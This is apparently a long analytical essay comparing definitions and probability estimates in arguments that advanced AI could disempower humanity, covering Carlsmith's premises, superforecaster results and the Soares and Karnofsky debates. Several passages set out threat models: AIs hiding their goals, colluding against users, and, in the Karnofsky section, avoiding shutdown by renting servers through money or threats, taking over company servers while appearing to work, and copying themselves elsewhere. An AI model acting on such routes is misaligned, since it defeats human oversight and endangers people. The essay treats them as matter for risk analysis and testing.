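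In the argument about superintelligence, the probability that people build the dangerous system is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

In the argument about APS systems, the probability of building them is 0.8. Half of the futures with APS systems also contain a superintelligence and half don't, so the probability of catastrophe given APS systems is

(0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.35

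and the total is 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28. Here are the same numbers as 100 equally likely futures:

| Most capable AI that people build | Futures | Catastrophes caused by AI of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing as capable as an APS system | 20 | Not counted |
| APS systems, but no superintelligence | 40 | 4 |
| Superintelligence | 40 | 24 |

The argument about superintelligence covers only the bottom row. The APS argument also covers the four catastrophes caused by lesser systems. The number of catastrophes covered rises from 24 to 28, but the share of relevant futures that end in catastrophe falls from 60% to 35%.

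Lowering the threshold raises the total by including the four possible catastrophes that the argument about superintelligence left out. The world is no more dangerous than before, so one person can accept both totals. If *a* is the probability of building APS systems, *s* the probability of superintelligence given APS systems, and *l* the probability that lesser systems cause a catastrophe when there is no superintelligence, the lower threshold adds *a*(1 − *s*)*l*. This can't be negative, but it is large only if there is a good chance that AI stops short of superintelligence and is still dangerous.

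The effect of lowering the threshold therefore depends on why someone is sceptical. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible would set *s* to zero, so the first argument would give zero and the second 0.08. Someone who thinks that only a superintelligence could take over would set *l* to zero, so both arguments would give 0.24 and lowering the threshold would gain nothing.

A writer who uses "advanced AI" for both kinds of system could combine the higher probability from each argument without noticing. The APS argument gives a 0.8 probability that people will build the system, and the superintelligence argument gives a 0.6 probability that the system will cause a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives 0.48, which is twice the correct figure for superintelligence and far above the 0.28 for APS systems.

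Real forecasts are more complicated than the example because weaker systems will probably come first. If they cause a catastrophe, humans may never build a superintelligence, so an estimate of *s* has to account for that possibility.

### How much harm could lesser systems do?

Carlsmith compares the trillion dollars of damage in his fourth premise to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. The pandemic did not bring humans close to losing control of their future, so an AI disaster could also cause many trillions of dollars of damage without bringing them close to it.

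Weaker systems would also face more effective opposition. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* predicts that a world with APS systems will have much better ways of detecting and containing bad behaviour than existed in 2021, partly because some AIs will help. A serious incident could lead to product recalls, new laws or an international ban. Carlsmith points out that several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and people have avoided cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons.

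Carlsmith doubts that early warnings from AIs' clumsy attempts to seek power will be enough. Punishing an AI for lying might only teach it to avoid lies that people would detect. More capable AIs would also be better at predicting which behaviour humans would catch, so warnings could become rarer while the problem remained. Even a clear warning might not stop everyone. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote.

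A lower threshold makes the argument easier to study because it includes some systems that people can survive, and researchers can learn from what happens when those systems fail. An argument that covers only systems nobody could stop has to take all its evidence from systems it doesn't cover.

### What the superforecasters thought

In 2022 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, to review Carlsmith's report. Open Philanthropy, his employer, paid for the work. The participants estimated the probability of each of his six premises and of the catastrophe as a whole, and answered further questions about AGI.

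Twenty-one people, ten of them listed as AI experts, first answered the questions on their own that September. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other superforecasters joined them. It reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest answers.

| Premise (by 2070, assuming the earlier premises) | Median, September 2022 | Lowest and highest, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
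|---|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 67.5% | 5% to 91.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 85% | 20% to 100% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 50% | 5% to 100% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 0.001% to 100% | 25% |
| This grows into permanent disempowerment | 13.5% | 0% to 70% | 5% |
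| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 0.1% to 100% | 40% |

The superforecasters' overall median in May 2023 was 1%, compared with 5% in Carlsmith's original report. But they were more confident than he was about each of the first three premises. Their medians for those three multiply to about 42%, twice his figure. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, while his multiply to about 25%.

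The superforecasters' answers look as one would expect if the threshold were low. They thought people would probably build APS systems and would probably find it hard to make them safe, but they didn't expect these systems to defeat humanity. The threshold can't explain the whole difference between these answers, since Carlsmith used the same definition and was much more worried.

Some of the difference may be about ethics rather than AI. The last premise is that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this largely an ethical question, and he saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it. He also wrote that the forecasters' written arguments hadn't moved him much, though their numbers had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

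The study also shows how much a threshold can affect a forecast of AI's arrival. The same superforecasters gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 but only a 40% chance of AGI. If every AGI would count as an APS system, half of that 80% was for futures with APS systems but no AGI by 2070. Carlsmith notes that the forecasts are compatible because the thresholds differ, but he isn't sure that the difference justifies such a large gap.

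They also gave a 6% chance that humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe by 2200 from losing control of AGI, if AGI existed by 2070. Multiplied by 40%, this comes to 2.4%, which is more than the 1% they gave for Carlsmith's whole argument. This doesn't contradict the arithmetic above, where a lower threshold could only raise the total, because the question about AGI allowed another 130 years for a catastrophe and didn't require all six of Carlsmith's premises to be true.

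### One definition, two answers

One of the AI experts among the superforecasters gave two sets of answers, based on two readings of "strategic awareness". Both sets affected the median, so Carlsmith averaged them. This kept one person from counting twice, but the average is hard to interpret because it combines answers to two different questions.

If the definition only requires an AI to know what power would do for it, people will very probably build one that qualifies, but it may have no tendency to seek power. If the AI must also use this knowledge in its plans, fewer AIs will qualify, but those that do are more likely to seek power. People who use the same definition can therefore still disagree about the threshold because they read the definition differently.

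Philosophers and AI researchers who had reviewed the report separately also disagreed widely about the opening premise. One put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at 10%, and another put it at more than 99%. They disagreed partly about the future, since the first expected progress to be slow. But the second was also hesitant about the definition of APS systems, so some of the gap between their estimates may come from having different systems in mind.

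### Soares's 77%

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gave probabilities for the three premises of the shorter version of the argument: 85% that people would be able to build the systems by 2070, 95% that safe ones would be much harder to build, and 95% that the unsafe ones would cause an existential catastrophe. The product is 77%, compared with about 5% for Carlsmith's version.

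Soares used a stricter definition of dangerous AI than Carlsmith did. All else being equal, this should have lowered his first probability and raised his last, and he agreed that it might have raised the last. But his first probability, 85%, was higher than Carlsmith's because he expected much faster progress. Carlsmith offered to consider a bet if the 85% really applied to a single system that could easily kill everyone with nanotechnology.

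The two also disagreed about how many futures belong in the middle row of the table above. Soares thought very few AIs would be able to do a trillion dollars' worth of damage but unable to kill everyone, and that AI might pass through that range of ability in a weekend. If he is right, *s* is close to 1 and lowering the threshold adds almost nothing.

Carlsmith expected people to have years of experience with APS systems before facing the most dangerous ones. He imagined an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before humans stopped it by turning off the internet and destroying many computers. He thought this would lead to research bans, and perhaps to threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change people's minds, but he thought the scenario was too specific to be likely.

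Soares was also pessimistic about smaller warnings. He called Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this fairly persuasive but replied that the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had produced a strong reaction.

### Does multiplying premises make the answer too low?

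Soares suspected that much of the difference between 5% and 77% came from the form of Carlsmith's argument. People like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. If they give about 50% to each of *n* premises, the product is about 1/2ⁿ, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the results for six premises (about 1.6%) and three (12.5%).

This problem is called the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares's example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages. A candidate who gets through the early stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought and should have a much better chance in the later ones. A forecaster who doesn't account for this will underestimate the candidate's overall chance of winning the nomination.

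Soares found signs of the same problem in his own numbers. His quick probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises multiplied to 69%, although his answers to the three-premise version had given 77%. He took this as evidence that he hadn't made his later probabilities extreme enough.

One superforecaster's six probabilities multiply to about 0.4%, but the same person put the overall chance of catastrophe at 15%. The separate answers may have been much too low, or the person may have had a broader kind of catastrophe in mind when giving the overall figure.

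An argument with fewer premises isn't necessarily more accurate. Carlsmith imagines someone predicting that you will win the lottery and then, next New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. This prediction requires several unlikely events, and stating it as a single premise would only hide them. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe needs at least three separate claims: that AI will arrive in time, that making it safe is a hard problem, and that humans will fail to solve it.

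Soares also objected to the choice of which outcome to divide into steps. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, survival requires only one of them to go right, which makes survival look easy. In Soares's example, survival instead requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research community. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. These weren't Soares's own estimates, and Carlsmith replied that humans might not need all three to survive. Still, the example shows that multiplication can make either outcome look unlikely.

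The threshold affects how many premises an author needs. Carlsmith's threshold is low, so he has one premise that AI systems cause serious damage and another that the damage grows into disempowerment. An argument that defined the dangerous system as one able to take over the world could be shorter and less subject to the bias Soares describes, but its first premise would be much harder to support.

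### Newer forecasts

All these probabilities date from 2021 to 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. Since then, at least one of the superforecasters' predictions about AI has proved too late. ForecastBench compares how well AI systems and humans predict future events. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that 17 entries already rank above the superforecasters on the benchmark's preliminary leaderboard, which covers questions built from datasets.

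Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that some superforecasters had foreseen an early win for AI, mainly because they thought the test's design made one more likely, and not because of real forecasting ability. Even so, the result is a reason to distrust the slower forecasts from the earlier study, such as a 12% chance of AGI by 2043. It is much weaker evidence about disempowerment, because AI could arrive decades earlier than the superforecasters expected and still be something humans can control, though they would have less time to learn how.

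Recent estimates of the risk are as far apart as the old ones. MacAskill puts it at 1–10%, while Yudkowsky and Soares consider it nearly certain. These estimates aren't directly comparable, because the definitions differ and Yudkowsky and Soares assume that someone builds a superintelligence.

### Did the first argument fail?

The definition of the dangerous system changed from superintelligence in 2014 to AGI in 2020 and APS systems in 2021. A critic might suspect that the argument about superintelligence had failed and that its supporters had looked for another argument for the same conclusion.

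Tom Adamczewski had already described changes of this kind in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). In his account, Bostrom's argument focused on AIs with the wrong goals, assumed that AI would improve in a sudden jump, and concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely. The jump mattered because it would let one AI get far ahead of everyone else, prevent people from solving the problem by trial and error, and let an AI hide its real goals until it was too powerful to stop.

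Later arguments dropped some of these features. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that even gradual progress could leave AIs in charge and cause human values to fade in importance, but they didn't seem to have a firm view on whether this would be an existential catastrophe. Others worried about AI misuse, war between great powers, or competition that slowly destroyed what humans value. Adamczewski thought these newer arguments were generally less detailed than the earlier ones, and that it wasn't always clear which argument people believed.

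He credited many of his ideas to Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher at the same institute. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview published by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris in 2020, Garfinkel said he had at first found the classic arguments convincing but now had several doubts. He was more sympathetic to some newer arguments, but much of the case for them consisted of a few recent blog posts. He didn't think that was enough to justify asking large numbers of people to change careers.

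Garfinkel thought AI might become more general gradually. By the time one system could do everything a person can do, other systems might already be superintelligent in many different ways, and people would probably have seen smaller versions of the safety problems. If so, there is good reason to use a lower threshold, because very powerful systems would exist before AGI. The problems would also be easier to notice in time.

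Ngo noticed similar changes in a 2019 discussion. His possible explanations included that new people had joined the field and disagreed with the original arguments, that the original authors had changed their minds, and that readers had misunderstood what those authors thought was essential. He thought either of the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Another participant replied that any important field would change in this way to some extent, so it should count against the field only if there was more change than one would expect.

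Someone else suggested that progress in AI had made it unnecessary to keep the old assumption that an AI will first improve itself until it has the abilities to take over the world. If a takeover requires five abilities instead of 500, developers might build all five directly. On this view, a lower threshold is a response to evidence about how people build AI.

Carlsmith replied to the charge in a footnote to his report. He agreed that the arguments had shifted in some places but thought their "basic thrust" had been "pretty constant". The basic idea is that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and, if their objectives were bad, might have reasons to disempower humans. Carlsmith doesn't treat a sudden jump in ability as essential to this idea, though some people do. One reader of Adamczewski's summary described how a catastrophe might happen without a jump. AI accidents could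 get worse for decades while countries argued about the cause, with some banning research and others speeding it up.

There is some confusion about what Bostrom's argument assumed. Carlsmith distinguishes fast progress, which takes little time, from discontinuous progress, which is much faster than one would have predicted from past trends. Progress could be fast and still follow a trend that was already steep. Bostrom expected fast progress from human level to superintelligence, and his takeover scenario has one AI far ahead of the rest. It is less clear that his argument required a break from past trends.

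Carlsmith is right that the central idea survived, but it is so general that it could survive almost any change to the premises, so its survival doesn't show that the original premises were sound. His report supplied the detail that critics said the newer arguments lacked, but Garfinkel, who reviewed it, put the overall risk at only about 0.4%.

### Easier or harder to refute?

We should be suspicious of a new definition if it protects an argument from an objection and gives critics nothing new to test. Ngo's change protected the argument from people who doubted that an AI could quickly rewrite itself into a superintelligence, but on balance it made his argument easier to refute. He relied instead on AIs generalising to tasks they hadn't practised, which researchers can test on existing models. He also kept superintelligence as the later stage and set a stricter standard for it than Bostrom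 had.

The effect of Carlsmith's change is harder to judge. An APS system can be a specialist, so an AI that is bad at biology could still qualify if it is very good at hacking. A defender could also use his strict sense of planning to dismiss counterexamples, by saying that an AI that makes plans but never seeks power isn't planning in that sense.

Carlsmith gave his premises probabilities and a deadline of 2070. The first will be false if nobody can build APS systems by then. Another involves a trillion dollars of damage, which everyone would notice. But his conclusion is hard to refute because he did not claim that catastrophe was likely. If 2070 arrives without one, that will be the outcome he thought most probable. Critics therefore have to argue against his premises, as many of his reviewers did.

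In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares raised the threshold again. A better explanation for these changes is that these authors never agreed on one definition. Soares had set the APS definition aside as soon as he reviewed it. If supporters had instead lowered the threshold because the argument about superintelligence failed, it would be odd for two of the best-known ones to return to that argument.

A single superintelligence built with current techniques that left everyone alive would refute their claim, but nobody can safely run that test. The good behaviour of weaker AIs can't refute it, because the claim is about superintelligence. Critics can still challenge the reasons behind it, for example by showing that developers have learned to choose an AI's goals and that their methods keep working as AIs become more capable.

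## Whom the system must surpass, and at what

Yudkowsky and Soares write about an AI that beats every human at almost every mental task, while Carlsmith's AI only has to beat the best humans at a few. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AIs could be dangerous without being better than people at anything. His Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes AIs that are about as capable as humans but could come to outnumber them.

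| Dangerous system | Whom it must match or surpass | At what |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Humans in general, or the best human minds | Virtually all domains |
| Ngo's superintelligence | All of humanity, coordinating globally | Virtually all domains |
| Carlsmith's APS system | The best humans | Some tasks that bring power |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's superintelligence | Every human | Almost every mental task |
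| Karnofsky's population of AIs | One human per copy, and humanity in total numbers and resources | Anything a person can do from a computer |

These writers set such different standards partly because they disagree about where power comes from. If it comes mainly from the quality of individual minds, one brilliant AI could be dangerous while a million ordinary ones might not be. The million are the bigger worry if power comes mainly from numbers, tools and organisation.

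### Three hundred million copies

Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. He considers only whether the AIs could win, and leaves why they would want to for later posts.

His estimate of their numbers uses a report by Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress by comparing the computation in AI systems with that in the human brain. Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP (single steps of arithmetic), and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing power that trained the AI could then run it for

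10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.

A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of running time, or enough to run 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the number of people who work for Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. A full-time job takes about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so the copies, which don't sleep, would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion people. They could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it, so Karnofsky thinks there could quickly be billions of them.

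Several of these assumptions look different in 2026. Karnofsky considered 2036 fairly soon, but many forecasters now expect human-level AI years earlier. This probably lowers the number of copies, since he notes that a later date would raise it. The best models also now often reason at length before they answer, which takes much more computation than answering at once. If each copy needed 100 times as much computation as Karnofsky assumed, the same hardware could run only 3 million copies for a year. That is still more than the active and reserve members of the US armed forces, but far fewer than the world's population.

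Karnofsky also simplified by imagining a single AI system. Several companies now have leading models within months of one another. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* objects that his scenario leaves out competition between countries, which would struggle over chips and raw materials and might see a world with one dominant AI as a threat to their existence.

Karnofsky had answered a similar objection by arguing that a balance of power between companies or governments doesn't protect people if all their AIs cooperate against humans. In that case, he writes, what matters is how the AIs' total number and resources compare with ours.

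This answer depends mostly on coordination, which Karnofsky assumes at the start. Copies of one model might cooperate easily, but rival companies' models would have less in common. If AIs gradually became better at coordinating, people should also see small conspiracies before a worldwide one. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which people avoid doomed attacks on the government and then join in quickly once they see a real chance. Researchers could test part of this by giving separately developed AIs opportunities to gain by colluding against their users and checking whether they collude.

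AIs would also need electricity, chips and somewhere to run, so some critics conclude that even a superintelligence would want to keep us alive to supply them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) replies that a superintelligence could get what it needed by trading on financial markets, manipulating people and hacking. The reply relies on Bostrom's definition, so it may not apply to Karnofsky's AIs, which are no more persuasive than people.

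Karnofsky therefore describes how AIs with ordinary human skills might avoid shutdown. They could use money or threats to get people to rent servers and buy property for them, and use these as a headquarters for making money and building weapons. They might also take over a company's own servers while appearing to work hard for it. He thinks running only a few AIs would not remove the danger, because one that escaped could copy itself onto other computers and would have little competition for them.

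### Engineers and six-year-olds

Soares's comparison between engineers and six-year-olds challenges anyone who relies on counts of workers or hours. He compares 100,000 hours of trained engineers' time, or about 50 people working for a year, with a million hours of six-year-olds' time, or about 500 children working for a year. The children would not write a database even with ten times as many hours.

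Carlsmith took the example seriously, suggesting in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that there could be a similar gap between a neural network with 10¹⁵ parameters and one with 10¹⁶. Developers might cross that gap quickly and see a dramatic rise in ability. He doubted that ability always jumps like this, and Soares agreed that someone 90% of the way to a design for molecular machines could do many impressive things, though not 90% of saving the world.

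Soares worries about AIs that can carry out long chains of thought, and a simple model shows why length matters. Suppose a design takes 100 steps and every step has to be right. A designer who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a correct design with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 90% per step, the probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. The weaker designer would need roughly 14,000 attempts to match one attempt by the stronger, and somebody would still have to recognise which design worked.

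If the designers can check each step before going on to the next, the weaker designer needs only about 1.1 attempts per step, and most of the disadvantage disappears. But neither checking nor extra attempts will help if there is a step the weaker designer can't do at all, which is the six-year-olds' problem.

Whether many mediocre workers can replace a more capable one depends on how quickly the work lets them test their ideas. A thousand mediocre hackers can try a thousand ways into a computer, because a hacker usually finds out at once whether an attempt worked. Nobody can test the intermediate steps of a plan to win a war this way.

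Soares's example would count against Karnofsky, whose AIs have the skills of well-paid scientists, engineers and traders, only if a takeover required something that no number of human experts could do. It is much more troubling for people who hope that humanity's numbers will protect it from a superintelligence, because having eight billion of us might not help much if that AI surpassed us as engineers surpass six-year-olds.

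Researchers could test how far many copies of a weaker model can make up for its lack of depth by giving them and a strong model the same total computing budget and the same unfamiliar problems, some with steps the models can check and some without. If the weaker model keeps catching up as researchers add copies, Karnofsky's kind of argument gets stronger. If its results level off well below the strong model's, Soares is right about that kind of problem.

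### One power or all of them

The definitions also differ on how many things the system must be good at. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's distinction between superintelligence and "savant" AI, which is superhuman in a few areas and far below human level in others. A savant can never meet Bostrom's definition of the dangerous system, but it could meet Carlsmith's if it plans, understands power and is superhuman at something like hacking.

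*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the counterargument that there are many forms of power. Being good at one helps most when it provides a way to get the others. A very good trader can hire engineers and lawyers, but a very good engineer with no money, no allies and no legal right to own anything may remain an employee. Savants with different talents could also make up for one another's weaknesses, but this again requires them to cooperate.

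Researchers could use simulated companies and markets to test whether an AI with one outstanding skill can obtain what it lacks. If it usually fails at the same point, such as finding people to do physical work, a definition that requires only one or two powerful skills is too broad to be of much use in assessing the risk of takeover.

### Chimpanzees and mice

The best-known argument for depth is the comparison between humans and other apes, whose future now depends on us. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* describes how Yudkowsky used it in 2017 to answer François Chollet, an AI researcher who doubted there would be an intelligence explosion.

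Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* replies that greater intelligence never gave chimpanzees control over mice, so something else has to turn intelligence into control. It also points out that our control over other species has limits, and that a single human without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

Culture is the obvious candidate for the missing ingredient. People had brains much like ours for many thousands of years before they had cities or engines. The Industrial Revolution then increased human power enormously within a few generations, far too fast for evolution to have improved our brains. People's knowledge, tools and ways of organising work had changed instead.

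Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the comparison with apes is misleading because humans have symbolic language and a culture that accumulates knowledge, and chimpanzees have neither. Vinding calls this a "zero-to-one difference" that cannot happen again, since an AI could use language and culture better than we do but couldn't be the first to have them. Ngo attributes a similar objection to Christiano, who also thinks that AIs can't repeat this gain.

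If Vinding is right, we have less reason to expect a single cleverer mind to dominate us as we dominate chimpanzees. But the same history supports Karnofsky's argument, because it shows that a population can become vastly more powerful without any improvement in its brains. The AIs he describes would also begin with nearly everything humans have written, so they would build on our culture rather than invent their own.

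Carlsmith thinks a different disanalogy matters more. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control much of the process of building AI. This gives us a chance to choose what AIs want, though we can't infer from it how powerful they will be or whether we will use the chance well.

We can't fully separate the effects of brains and culture using history, because no society has ever had much better brains than ours. With AI, researchers can test the two separately by first giving a model better tools, more memory and more models to work with, then keeping those fixed and replacing the model with a better one. If the better model improves the group's ability to compete with other groups much more than the other changes did, the comparison with apes deserves more weight than Vinding gives it.

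### Intelligence without power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar view of human ability to the future of AI. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but not by becoming a superintelligence. According to dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the two sides disagree mainly because people who worry about superintelligence assume that greater capability leads more or less inevitably to greater power, while Narayanan and Kapoor don't.

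Capability is roughly how well an AI does a task, and power is how much it can change the world. An AI might design excellent aircraft routes and have no effect on air traffic. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the problems caused by not modernising it have become obvious. They think many limits on AI's power are of this kind, and should be. An AI can't remove these limits by improving its own design, so Narayanan and Kapoor say little about AIs that improve themselves.

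Narayanan and Kapoor also think that human abilities come from mastering tools, including AI, rather than from biology. Ngo's superintelligence has to outperform a humanity that has no help from other advanced AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor's humans would have that help. An AI that could defeat everyone alive today might be unable to defeat the same people if they had equally good AIs.

In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs that people turn to for help are part of the conspiracy. He also expects companies to place AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, and perhaps to let them operate robots and weapons. People would then be removing the outside limits on AI's power themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that keeping AI under control isn't especially hard, even if its goals are wrong. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, along with their claims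 that AI will spread slowly and that superintelligence is either meaningless or impossible.

Unusually, Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, objected that evolution on the African savanna was unlikely to produce the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they weren't relying on biology. They think that in forecasting, unlike chess, extra computation brings little benefit once a trained team has used the available data, because the remaining uncertainty is due to chance.

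In forecasting, AI and human results are close enough that the choice of human comparison matters. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI models have probably matched superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the AIs are being compared with human performance from two years ago.

The prediction allows AI to be as good as trained people, so a tie would not refute it. A fair test would give current AIs and current human teams the same questions at the same time, and run long enough to show whether the AIs do clearly better. The teams should have only simple software, because a team that could consult the AI could copy its answers. Persuasion is harder to test ethically but matters more for takeover, since many takeover scenarios need human accomplices. Even if AI clearly won at both tasks, the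 results would not show how much power the extra skill would bring. Finding that out would require looking at what people let AIs do.

### Two different gaps

Some of the disagreement about whom the system must surpass comes from different assumptions about how humans would lose control. In a comment on Adamczewski's post about the changing arguments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that two different gaps matter. One AI must be far ahead of the next-best AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If humans instead lose control gradually to many AIs, those AIs must be far ahead of humans but not of one another.

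In chess, no program dominates the rest. The best ones often draw with one another, but any of them will beat any human, so a human would never win a tournament open to everyone.

Bostrom's takeover scenario requires a large gap between the leading AI and its rivals. Carlsmith's and Karnofsky's arguments don't need this gap, because they consider the combined power of many AIs. Evidence that several companies' leading AIs are almost equally capable therefore makes Bostrom's scenario less likely, but does little to reassure anyone worried about a gradual loss of control.

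A small lead might also grow. Kokotajlo (2019) imagined projects that make discoveries and choose whether to publish them. A project that keeps its discoveries secret can still use those its rivals publish, so it may pull ahead even though its rivals together make more discoveries. He used this model to suggest how one project could get 0.3 to 3 years ahead.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* replies that a lead in ideas is different from a lead in time. Suppose every project keeps its ideas secret, each project's stock of ideas doubles every year, and the second project is six months behind. When the leader has 100 ideas, its rival has about 71. Three years later they have 800 and about 566. The gap has grown from 29 ideas to 234, but the rival is still six months behind. Whether that is enough for a takeover depends on what the leader could do in six months. Tracking this would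 require knowing how far apart the companies' best unreleased models are and whether the delay between them is growing.

If no AI gets far ahead, humans might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. *The Polarity Problem* suggests this could work even if most of the AIs had bad goals. But it warns that people could become civilian casualties in a long conflict between AIs, even if many of the AIs were on our side.

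Gradual loss of control leaves more time to notice that something is wrong. Shah isn't satisfied with the answer that people will fix bad goals early on. An AI's faults might be obvious but hard to correct, and people might keep using it because it did its work well enough. Shah expects humanity to cope, but admits that this is mostly faith in humanity rather than a worked-out account of how it would.

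We can't learn much about the size of this gap between AIs and humans from benchmarks that compare AIs with individual experts. It would be more useful to know whether people, helped by AIs they have good reason to trust, can still find mistakes in the decisions they have handed to AIs and take those decisions back. A company could try this now by running a department without its AIs for a week.

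## Whether the system must be an agent

People would find it much harder to regain control of decisions from AIs that were trying to keep that control. All four main formulations predict such AIs, but they introduce agency at different points in the argument.

| Formulation | How the dangerous system comes to be an agent | How this could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | The definition leaves it open, and Bostrom argues for it separately | People build a superintelligence that only answers questions |
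| Ngo, 2020 | A separate premise | Training produces great ability but few traits of an agent |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Part of the definition | Few systems ever meet the definition |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | It follows from competence at "steering" | An AI does excellent work without lasting aims |

### Arguing for agency, defining it and deriving it

Ngo treated agency separately from intelligence because he didn't think an intelligent system would necessarily be an agent. The human visual system is very useful but has no goals of its own, and he could imagine language models developing in the same way. He expected AIs to become agents only if their training rewarded the relevant abilities. Training in a complicated simulated world would probably reward them, because planning ahead is useful there, but training on questions and answers might not.

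Carlsmith's definition of an APS system includes agency, so he had to ask whether anyone would build one. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives several reasons for doubt. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning, and a highly specialised system may need less of it than a general one. Companies might also avoid building agents because agents are dangerous or might deserve moral concern.

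On the other side, planning is very useful in unfamiliar situations that allow little trial and error. The cheapest way to automate many jobs might also be to train one general planner and adapt it to each. Carlsmith compares this to a world where people want tables and the cheapest wood is flammable. They have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if they would pay just as much for ones that don't burn. Agency might even appear by accident in a system trained only to predict text. Carlsmith gives the most weight to the usefulness of planning, and would find it a "substantial source of comfort" if agents turned out not to be uniquely useful.

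Carlsmith stresses that whether an AI seeks power is an empirical question, though a definition that includes agency can make it look like a matter of logic. An AI running an electricity grid might understand that more computers would help it and still never consider plans to seize them, much as most people rarely consider murder. But the AI would have to plan well, with an accurate picture of the world, while consistently skipping one useful kind of plan. Carlsmith thinks training an AI to do this might be easy in practice, but it sounds to him like "a delicate dance".

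Arguments that derive agency from something else can rest on a faulty inference. Thorstad points out that Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis uses the word "implying" to move from what would help many agents to what they will probably pursue. Several later authors state only the claim about what would help and call it the whole thesis. Thorstad adds that arguments for the claim about what agents will pursue often assume that an AI will behave like an optimiser of its goals, which may not be obvious.

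Yudkowsky and Soares's derivation has a similar gap between doing a task well and planning to do it. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo points out that AIs solved several "grand challenges", such as chess, with far less generality than people had expected. Carlsmith similarly notes that playing StarCraft and writing complex code seemed to require high-level planning, but in 2021 nobody could say whether the systems that did these tasks were planning.

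### Soares and Carlsmith on awareness and planning

Soares and Carlsmith debated both of these conditions in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Soares doubted that strategic awareness mattered very much. He was thinking partly of AIs that might carry out a "pivotal action", one that would prevent anyone else's AI from destroying the world. If someone managed this, he thought the AI was about equally likely to be strategically aware or not.

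Carlsmith agreed that an AI without strategic awareness might be able to end the danger, but replied that this is different from being an AI worth worrying about. He needed strategic awareness only for his argument about instrumental convergence. Soares also expected any AI that killed us to have strategic awareness, so the two disagreed less on this point than it first appeared.

They disagreed more about planning. Soares argued that any AI able to design working nanotechnology was already planning, because it had to concentrate on the few details that affect what the machine will do. He compared making a working plan without considering consequences with drawing an accurate picture of a maze without ever having looked at it.

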